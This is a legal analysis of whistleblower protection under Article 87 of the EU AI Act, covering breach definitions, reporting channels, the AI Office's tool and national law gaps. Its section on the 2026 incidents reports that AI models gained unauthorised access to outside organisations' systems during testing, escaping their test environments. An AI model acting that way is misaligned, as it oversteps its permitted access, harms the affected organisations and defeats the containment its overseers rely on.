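# Whistleblower protection under Article 87 of the EU AI Act and its gaps

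## What Article 87 says and how the protection works

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for uses it classes as high-risk, and puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of what happens inside those companies is visible to staff but not to regulators. Article 87 therefore extends the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, to AI. The Directive sets minimum protection across the EU for people who report breaches of listed areas of EU law. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026.

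The scope of Article 87's protection is disputed. Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Paris learns that managers cut a safety test short before staff began using a new model internally. The engineer thinks serious harm could follow, but no rule clearly forbids what the managers did. If the engineer loses their job for telling the authorities, does EU law help?

EU law is fairly clear in two cases. It protects someone who reports a breach of the AI Act or reasonably believes they are reporting one. The Directive does not protect someone who reports a practice that neither breaks a rule nor defeats the purpose of one, however dangerous the practice may be. The engineer in Paris falls between these cases, and whether they are protected depends on definitions that legislators wrote in 2019 with fields such as public procurement and food safety in mind.

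### Article 87 and its starting date

Article 87 is a single sentence, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. It says the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Recital 172, one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles, adds only that these people should have protection under EU law. Neither text mentions danger, risk or harm. The protection applies to reports of infringements, and the Directive sets all the other rules.

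Article 87 applies the Whistleblower Directive through a cross-reference in the AI Act. This is slightly unusual, because for six other laws Parliament and Council amended the Directive itself. The difference ought not to matter to an insider (anyone who learns of a practice through work with an AI company), except that a directive takes effect through national laws, and some of those may need updating to cover the AI Act.

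Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, even though the EU postponed large parts of the AI Act in July 2026. That is the general start date in the original *Article 113, EU AI Act*, which sets different dates for some chapters and articles but not for Article 87. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, changes only the paragraph of Article 113 that contains these exceptions. It amends nothing between Article 77 and Article 95, so the wording of Article 87 is also unchanged. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone.

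The Omnibus did postpone the main body of duties for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. So for now the protection covers reports about some rules that do not yet apply. An insider who reports today that a recruitment system fails the Act's high-risk requirements will struggle to point to an infringement. The duties on general-purpose models, however, have applied since August 2025.

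### Who can report, and what counts as a breach

Article 4 of the Directive covers people in the private or public sector who acquired their information through work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of contractors or suppliers. This list should cover the freelance testers whom AI companies hire to probe their models. Former staff are covered for what they learned during the working relationship, and applicants for what they learned during recruitment. The protective measures also extend to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report, and to "facilitators" who help the reporting person in confidence.

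That last category is narrower than it sounds. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, note that only natural persons can be facilitators, which leaves out support organisations. (Santeri Koivula is an EU Fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies. Both organisations have a stake in how widely people read the law.)

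Article 5 defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that may "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules" in the areas covered. Koivula and Koch describe the second meaning as the "spirit of the law". For example, a company might arrange its training runs so that a model stays, on paper, just under the threshold at which extra safety duties begin. Even if this broke no rule, an insider could argue that it defeated the purpose of the threshold. An insider could not make this argument on a subject where the AI Act has no rule, because there would be no purpose to defeat.

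Insiders can report a breach before it happens. Article 5(2) covers reasonable suspicions about actual or potential breaches that have occurred or "are very likely to occur", and about attempts to hide them. "Very likely" refers to the breach, not the harm it might cause. This distinction matters for AI, where people tend to worry about unlikely events with terrible consequences. If a company is about to skip a mandatory risk assessment, a breach is very likely even when the resulting harm is remote. A practice that complies with every rule does not count as a likely breach, even if it carries a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe.

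Under Article 6(1) of the Directive, the insider must also have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Article 6 does not require the insider to prove the breach or to have a particular motive. The insider keeps the protection even if an investigation later clears the company.

The half of the test that concerns scope helps an engineer who makes a sensible mistake about a complicated law. It does much less for one who has read the Act closely, or taken advice, and concluded that the practice is legal, because that person can hardly claim to have believed otherwise. Under this wording, the better-informed insider may have weaker protection, unless someone can identify a rule whose purpose the practice defeats.

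### Where to report, and when to go public

An insider can report to the employer (internal reporting), to a competent public authority (external reporting) or to the public (public disclosure). The conditions are stricter only for public disclosure.

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. Under Article 9, they have to acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Many AI start-ups are too small to fall under the general duty, though the threshold does not apply in some fields, such as financial services, and member states may lower it for risky activities.

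The insider does not have to use this channel first. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation, but Article 10 allows a report directly to an authority. National authorities work to a similar timetable. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or up to six months in duly justified cases. They must follow up diligently and, if the matter is outside their competence, pass the report to the authority that can handle it and tell the insider they have done so. Each country decides whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports. An insider who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected if the other conditions are met.

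Going public is riskier because Article 15 protects it on only three grounds. It protects an insider who has already reported externally, with or without reporting internally first, and has seen no appropriate action within the deadlines. It also protects someone who goes straight to the public with reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would lead to retaliation or is unlikely to succeed, for instance because evidence may disappear or the authority may be colluding with the company. The third ground, which is the most relevant to AI, is a reasonable belief that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as in an emergency or where there is a risk of irreversible damage.

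Article 15 of the Directive lets an insider skip the authorities and speak publicly about a breach if it is dangerous enough. A dangerous practice that is lawful is still not a breach, so Article 15 falls short of a danger standard, which would protect reports of serious danger whether or not any law had been broken.

### What the protection consists of

The main protection is a ban on retaliation, meaning any unjustified harm to a person at work because of a report. Article 19 of the Whistleblower Directive lists many examples, including dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, bad references, harassment, damage to reputation on social media and early termination of a contract for services. The ban also covers threats and attempts to retaliate, as well as blacklisting across an industry, which matters in AI, where a handful of companies employ most of the people able to do the work.

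Bans of this kind often fail for lack of proof, since an employer can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal. Article 21(5) therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once the insider establishes that they made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the report caused the detriment, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". In Koivula and Koch's example, an employee reports that a highly capable model has inadequate cybersecurity, contrary to Article 55 of the AI Act. If the company dismisses that employee a month later and cites poor performance, it must prove that performance was the reason.

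The Directive also removes much of the force of confidentiality agreements. Under Article 21(2), a person who reports in accordance with the Directive does not breach any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Article 24 prevents any agreement, policy or condition of employment from waiving these rights, including through a clause that sends future disputes to arbitration. The immunity covers only what is necessary to reveal the breach, so an engineer who publishes an entire internal archive to prove one point would not be protected for the rest. It also does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as breaking into a computer system.

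Article 21(7) also treats the disclosure of trade secrets as lawful when the insider meets the Directive's conditions. Koivula and Koch write that the disclosure must also serve the public interest, but Article 21 has no separate public-interest test. An authority that receives trade secrets may use them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

If retaliation happens anyway, member states must provide remedies, including interim relief while a case is pending and full compensation for the damage. Koivula and Koch also list reinstatement and back pay, although the Directive leaves the form of the remedy to national law. Article 23 of the Directive requires penalties for anyone who obstructs reporting, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings or reveals a reporting person's identity. Insiders who knowingly report false information also face penalties.

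Article 3 of the Directive leaves member states' responsibility for national security untouched, and the Directive does not apply to reports about defence or security procurement unless a specific EU act covers them. It also does not override rules on classified information, legal and medical professional privilege, the secrecy of judges' deliberations or criminal procedure. These limits matter little to most AI staff, but they matter more to people working on military contracts and to in-house lawyers. In-house lawyers may be among the first to hear that a launch carries legal risk, and privilege protects their communications with the client.

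### The AI Office's Whistleblower Tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It opened its own online channel for insiders, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, on 24 November 2025, according to MLex's *New tool for whistleblowing on EU's AI law has launched, Commission says* (2025). The European Commission says that people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems within the AI Office's remit, can use the tool to send reports and documents anonymously in any EU language. They can then follow progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving a name. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, adds that reports may also concern deployers (organisations that use an AI system) that the AI Office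 supervises directly.

That remit grew in 2026. The European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to give the AI Office exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the Office now generally oversees chatbots from companies that train their own models. National authorities still oversee other systems, and the tool does not replace those authorities, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The AI Office also takes ordinary complaints through two other channels, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* found that both require the complainant's name.

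According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, decide within fourteen whether it is competent to handle it, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which discloses that it advised on the channel's policies, calls the framework promising but says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

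When the Commission launched the tool, it invited information about possible violations of the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. This covers more than the Directive's definition of a breach. An insider such as the engineer in Paris can therefore report a lawful but dangerous practice to the AI Office and expect staff to treat the report as confidential. However, the invitation does not protect the insider from dismissal if the employer works out who sent the report.

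Article 87 did not apply for the first eight months after the tool opened, so it did not protect even reports of plain violations. In published answers quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission warned insiders that they had no legal protection against retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a suspected breach of the AI Act. Confidentiality was the main safeguard. According to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission added that the Directive might already cover some AI-related activities under product safety, consumer protection, data protection or information security.

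AIWI went further and argued that the AI Act is a product-safety law, so the Directive already covered it. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2 of the Directive, which protects reports on product safety where they concern the EU acts listed in its annex, and it would make Article 87 largely redundant. The narrower point is sound, since the same conduct can breach both the AI Act and an older law.

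The gap closed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models the same day, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 87 has no transitional rule for an insider who reported in the spring of 2026 and faced retaliation in the autumn. A court would have to decide whether the protection covers that earlier report.

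Insiders now have to choose between reporting to EU authorities and reporting to a national one. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, thought insiders could probably report directly to EU authorities but would probably get the strongest protection by going through national ones. But the text does not support a difference in protection against retaliation. Article 6(4) protects people who report breaches to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". The ban on retaliation, the shifted burden of proof and the immunity from confidentiality agreements should therefore all apply to a report made through the tool.

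Their advice makes more sense for the rules surrounding the protection. The Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, so its duties to acknowledge reports, follow up and give feedback bind national authorities. The AI Office keeps to similar deadlines because it has promised to. National authorities must also help insiders in proceedings about retaliation. Under Article 15, an insider who wants to go public after official inaction must first have reported externally "in accordance with" the chapter on national channels. An employer could argue that a report to the AI Office alone does not meet that condition. Article 6(4) gives the insider a good reply, but they would have to make that argument in court.

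However, the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A national authority that receives a report about one has to forward it, which takes time and lets more people see the file. The Directive does not prevent an insider from reporting to both bodies, and doing so looks safer for someone who may later want to speak publicly.

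## The case that existing law already covers most serious dangers

The engineer in Paris may be in a better position than the Directive's definition of a breach suggests. Most of the rules the Directive covers are specific, such as a limit on what a factory may emit. The AI Act's main duty on the most capable models is much more open-ended, because it requires companies to find the serious dangers and deal with them. So someone who reports an unaddressed danger will often also be reporting a possible breach.

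### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Systemic risk includes foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider that knows of such a danger and does nothing may breach Article 55 even if no rule mentions the particular practice.

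A duty this general leaves room for argument about how much mitigation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and independent experts led the drafting. Its safety chapter, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also add a safety margin to allow for, among other things, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable.

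The chapter defines "use" to include use by the company itself, which helps the engineer in Paris. If managers cut short a test that the company's risk decision depended on, and staff then began using the model, the engineer can point to a commitment that the company seems to have broken. But the chapter requires a full risk assessment only before release, with lighter checks earlier, and the Act's exemption for research also complicates the case. An insider has a simpler case if the company left a bad test result out of its report to the AI Office or missed a deadline for reporting an incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

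The Code is not law, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A departure from the Code is therefore only evidence of a breach. That may be enough for an insider, because staff have good reason to suspect an infringement when their company abandons the method it promised to follow.

A bigger limitation is that Article 55 covers few companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Staff at other AI companies have to rely on a different rule.

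Measure 8.3 of the chapter also covers retaliation. Its examples of a "healthy risk culture" include informing workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The person does not have to report a breach, so for these risks the wording amounts to a danger standard. However, non-retaliation is only an example of the culture that signatories commit to promoting, and a dismissed engineer would struggle to enforce an example in court.

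The wording is firmer for independent evaluators. Signatories commit not to take legal or technical action against those who follow certain rules, such as the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. AIWI's *Policy* page says the group pressed for non-retaliation commitments that insiders could rely on, but the final text does not provide them. The chairs named whistleblower protection as one of the legal gaps still to fill.

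### When the insider knows that no rule applies

The Directive's reasonable grounds test makes Article 55 more useful to insiders. Nobody yet knows exactly what the article requires, because the AI Office has been able to enforce it only since August 2026. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether a safety test was adequate, and an insider could reasonably side with either view. A memo from the company's lawyers calling the practice legal would be only one piece of evidence about whether the insider had reasonable grounds.

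AIWI tells insiders that it is enough if the information "may have constituted a violation of the law". This is looser than the wording of Article 6, but it fits Article 5(2), which includes reasonable suspicions.

Suppose, by contrast, that a small company builds a specialised model for designing proteins, and an employee fears that it could help someone make a dangerous virus. The model is not general-purpose, so Article 55 does not cover it, and the employee knows this. Unless some other law applies, the employee has no breach to report under the Directive. If the employee told the authorities that they knew the model was legal, the employer could use that admission to argue that the report was not protected.

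### Human rights law and trade secrets

Other European law protects some disclosures of lawful conduct. In the leading case, Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist confidential documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies in the LuxLeaks affair. Luxembourg's courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by twelve votes to five that this violated his freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights (Voorhoof, 2023, *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg LuxLeaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*).

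In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights said that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights can cover reports of legal but "reprehensible" conduct, including by private companies. The court gave most weight to reports of unlawful acts, less to reports of reprehensible ones, and least to information that merely starts a public controversy. But it added that information about lawful conduct may still be particularly important, and cited an earlier case about staff shortages in care for the elderly. A report that an AI company has left its safety team too small to do its job would be similar.

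This protection is wider than the Directive's but harder to predict. The European Court of Human Rights weighs six factors:

- whether the person could have used another channel
- the public interest in the information
- whether the information is authentic
- the harm to the employer
- the person's good faith
- the severity of the penalty

Under the Directive, an insider who meets the conditions does not have to justify the harm to the employer or explain their motives. The Court also expects employees to go to a superior or an authority before going public, except in some cases, such as when the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business. That exception could often apply at an AI company.

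An insider cannot know how judges will weigh all this, and Halet waited about ten years for the final judgment. The Convention also binds states, so someone dismissed by a private company must first persuade the national courts to apply it.

The Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, offers a narrower defence. Under Article 5, courts must reject a trade secrets claim against a person who disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Since illegal activity is listed separately, "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" presumably include some lawful conduct. Article 5 may be where Koivula and Koch found the public-interest condition that Article 21 of the Whistleblower Directive lacks. The defence works only against trade secrets claims, so it would not stop the company from dismissing the engineer.

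### Reasons for tying protection to breaches

Defenders of the current law can also argue that it is sensible to protect only reports of breaches. In Halet's case, Luxembourg's government argued that the Whistleblower Directive accounts for harm to employers by setting strict conditions for protection, whereas the Court weighs that harm case by case. The breach requirement is one of these conditions, and an insider who meets them all gets a fairly definite right to protection.

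Legal certainty matters to both sides. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) stresses that people must be able to understand their rights before deciding whether to report. "Danger" is harder to define than "breach", especially in AI, where two honest engineers can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model is safe.

Another reason is confidentiality, which often protects people other than the employer, such as customers. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could also help an attacker. Both are stronger arguments against publication than against a confidential report to the AI Office, whose staff need such details to do their job.

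Employers also have a claim to fairness. Article 22 of the Directive guarantees people and companies accused in a report the presumption of innocence and the right to defend themselves. A company accused of breaking a rule can show that it complied. Proving that a model poses no serious danger is much harder, and a company may feel entitled to rely on the rules that legislators wrote. Employees also owe their employer some loyalty, although the European Court of Human Rights does not treat that duty as absolute.

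Limiting protection to specific areas of EU law may itself create uncertainty and discourage people from reporting, which would weaken the argument from certainty. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society groups, gives this warning in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, for which it gathered evidence in five countries. An engineer with a safety concern may not know which area of law it belongs to.

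### France, Ireland and Germany

Under Article 2(2) of the Directive, member states may protect reports on other subjects, and a large majority do, according to the European Commission. Most of the extensions the Commission describes add kinds of breach, such as serious crimes or violations of labour law. France and Ireland also protect some reports that involve no breach.

Article 6 of France's 2016 "Sapin II" law defines whistleblowers to include people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, in good faith and without direct payment. The threat does not have to involve a breach, and since a 2022 reform it no longer has to be serious. The engineer in Paris therefore has a good claim to protection under French law, provided they use the right channel. Article 87 adds little to that claim.

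Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers information that a worker reasonably believes tends to show that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". This is close to a danger standard, and it may even cover a small chance of catastrophe, since people can be in danger when harm is unlikely. It applies more clearly to a model that helps make a virus than to one that manipulates voters, which may not endanger anyone's health or safety. Irish law matters in practice because several large AI developers run their European business from Dublin. However, when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated a specialist authority to receive reports about AI.

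Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 covers crimes, some lesser offences against rules that protect life, health or workers' rights, and breaches of the laws on a long itemised list, but it has no general category for danger. Legislators have to keep the list up to date. In December 2025 they amended one item just to replace a reference to Germany's IT security law (Forum Verlag, *Aktuelle Gesetzesänderungen*, 2025). If the engineer worked in Munich instead of Paris, they would need to identify a rule that the company had broken or whose purpose it had defeated.

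### Where national law does not name the AI Act

An early draft of Germany's law implementing the AI Act included an amendment to the whistleblower act to implement Article 87. The drafters evidently thought that German law needed changing. This raises the question of whether Article 87 protects insiders in countries whose law does not mention the AI Act.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Under Article 87, the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply", so supporters can argue that the Directive has covered AI Act infringements everywhere since 2 August 2026. However, the Directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation and does not address employers. The EU's Court of Justice has held since *Marshall* in 1986 that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party, and a company could argue that Article 87 does not change this.

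National courts must still interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can. This is easy in the few countries that protect reports of any breach of EU law. It should also be manageable where national law simply refers to the Directive as a whole. The Commission criticised that approach as too uncertain, but it suits Article 87. Interpretation is hardest where the law contains a closed list, because courts cannot read a statute to mean the opposite of what it says. A reference to the Directive's annex may not help either, because the annex does not include the AI Act. An insider left unprotected might be able to claim damages from the state, but damages would compensate poorly for a lost job.

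If AIWI's product safety argument were right, it would solve this problem, because national laws already cover product safety. But for manufactured goods, the Directive's annex relies on lists in Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The AI Act's full title names the nine laws it amends, and that regulation is not among them. The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, did add itself to those lists. The argument works better for AI inside products that the lists already cover, such as toys and machinery. The annex also includes the EU's general safety rules for consumer products, but these would not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

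The Directive might also cover breaches of the AI Act through Article 2(1)(c), which applies to "breaches relating to the internal market", since the Act rests largely on the EU's power to regulate that market. This argument seems better than AIWI's, but much of the legislation listed in the Directive's annex has the same legal basis. Parliament and Council would hardly have needed to list it if the general phrase already covered it.

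Even in countries that have added the AI Act, faults in national law may weaken the protection. In 2024 the Commission found several faults that affect the provisions an AI insider would most depend on. Several member states did not cover breaches that defeat the purpose of a rule, and several did not cover reasonable suspicions or breaches that are very likely to occur. Some did not explicitly protect people who report to EU institutions, which could matter to anyone using the AI Office's tool. Several made insiders report internally first, or allowed direct reports to an authority only in certain circumstances.

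The Commission did not say which countries had most of these faults, and some may have corrected them since. But in April 2026, Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* found that all 27 member states had passed laws but none yet fully complied. The Commission had taken countries to court for being late but had not yet taken enforcement action over the content of their laws.

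## The case that insiders reporting lawful dangers are left exposed

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. A few weeks earlier, news had broken that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but the signatories also objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are ...".

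The EU adopted the AI Act the same month, and it addresses part of this complaint. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misstates the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether this would break US law, and doubt that an employee dismissed for telling a government agency would have any legal recourse. In the EU, Article 55 would probably cover a model this capable, so the employee would probably be reporting a breach.

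The Act kept the principle that the signatories objected to. EU protection still depends on a breach, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that fall outside the Act's duties. Those duties are weakest before a model's release, when the gap between what insiders and outsiders know is largest.

### Research, testing and internal deployment

Two exemptions cause most of the difficulty. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

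These exemptions suit ordinary products, which seldom hurt anyone outside the company before they go on sale. But AI companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Companies also use models to help design and train their successors, and some researchers fear that this could speed up AI development until people can no longer understand or control the results.

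Unlike a 2025 Californian law, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment (a company's internal use of a model it has not released). Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but argues that it does in most cases. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives its Paris staff an internal coding assistant arguably puts that assistant into service.

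But Article 55 applies to models, and the Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market. Pistillo addresses this with Recital 97, which treats a company's own model as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal use involves such a system, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much work.

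Under the same recital, however, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exception covers a model that its own engineers use as a research assistant. An insider could reply that an assistant that helps build the next commercial model is essential to a product. The insider's argument seems stronger where the company depends heavily on the assistant, but no court has ruled on it.

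Pistillo reads the scientific research exemption narrowly. A general-purpose assistant that staff use for many tasks does not have research as its "sole purpose", and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To draw the line, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from product development. On this approach, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a system for making the company's next training run more efficient would not. Pistillo accepts that the line is blurred, since a basic discovery can end up in the next product.

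This affects how the engineer in Paris should word a report. The shortened safety test is testing before deployment, which Article 2(8) appears to exempt. The engineer has a stronger argument in reporting that staff in Paris are now using a model whose risks the company has not properly assessed. The argument is weaker if only staff in San Francisco use the model, because the company is then not supplying it for use in the EU. Koivula and Koch conclude that it is unclear whether risks arising only from internal deployment qualify for protection.

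### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report, which said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's incident. This raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that a company has never released.

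Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October the AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information. Among other things, the Office was asking developers of the most advanced models whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Lawyers questioned whether the Office had the power to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a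 model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", under an exception in Article 2(8). But it defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned trial better than an escape.

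The Commission had taken a broader position a few weeks earlier, when it told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement. If the duties apply throughout a model's life, an engineer who warns that a test environment is insecure may be reporting a breach. If the Act applies only after an escape, the same warning may be unprotected until the harm has happened, when it is least useful.

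Soares also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who says experts do not yet agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model a company is still testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not found that either OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act.

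For now, this uncertainty helps insiders in one respect. An engineer who relies on the Commission's public account of the law can make a good case that they had the reasonable grounds the Directive requires, and should stay protected even if a court later agrees with Scannell. But engineers who report after such a ruling could hardly make the same case.

But someone deciding whether to risk their career wants more than a good argument. The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. According to Euronews, the panel's experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported. Soares notes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier testing incident, in May. An employee who knows that a required report is missing has a much simpler case than one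 who thinks the tests themselves are unsafe.

### The postponed high-risk duties

The Omnibus created a temporary gap in a different part of the industry by postponing the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The duties begin in December 2027 for credit-scoring systems and, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a bank employee who finds that nobody properly supervises a credit-scoring system may have a serious concern but no breach of the Act's high-risk rules to report.

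The employee could argue that a breach is "very likely to occur" once the duties begin. This argument is weak in 2026, because the bank has more than a year to fix the system. It would be stronger in the autumn of 2027 if the bank had clearly decided to do nothing. Even then, Article 111 of the Act largely exempts systems that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so some systems may never be in breach.

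The gap is smaller than it looks from the dates alone. The Act's bans on certain manipulative and exploitative systems already apply. A credit-scoring system may also break data protection law, which the Directive has covered from the start. The postponement barely affects staff at the companies building the most capable models, because the Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. It has more effect on people at banks, recruitment firms and their software suppliers.

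### Staff in the United States

Most people who build the most capable models work outside the Directive's reach. AIWI estimates that about 15,000 people work at the AI frontier in the United States, about 5,000 of them in research and engineering.

These people can still be useful to the AI Office. The AI Act applies to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an engineer in California may well know about a breach. The Commission describes the users of its Whistleblower Tool as people with a professional connection to a provider, which would cover that engineer. The AI Office could use the engineer's report to question the company, demand documents or open an investigation.

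The Directive's protection against retaliation takes effect through the employment and civil law of the member states, which a Californian court would not normally apply to a dismissal in California. Koivula and Koch say the protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. On their reading, it covers someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract or abroad under an EU contract. Citizenship is irrelevant, so an American in OpenAI's Dublin office has protection that a French colleague in San Francisco lacks. The claim about people working abroad under EU contracts is less secure, because the Directive does not set out its territorial reach and an employer could contest the claim.

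The Directive also gives immunity to people who break confidentiality agreements to report a breach, but that immunity does not bind an American court. An engineer who sends internal documents to Brussels could therefore face a claim for breach of contract as well as dismissal.

American law does not fill the gap well. Bullock and Arnold note that California's general whistleblower statute protects only disclosures about violations of law. These must be violations of American law, so a breach of the AI Act would not count unless the same conduct broke a state or federal rule. California has since passed SB 53, which protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to certain recipients, such as the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The AI Office is not one of them, so an engineer might be protected when reporting a danger to the attorney general but not when reporting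 the same danger to the AI Office.

Anonymity is the main safeguard the EU system offers most American insiders. It protects them less reliably when few people know about the problem, as is likely with an unreleased model.

### Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals
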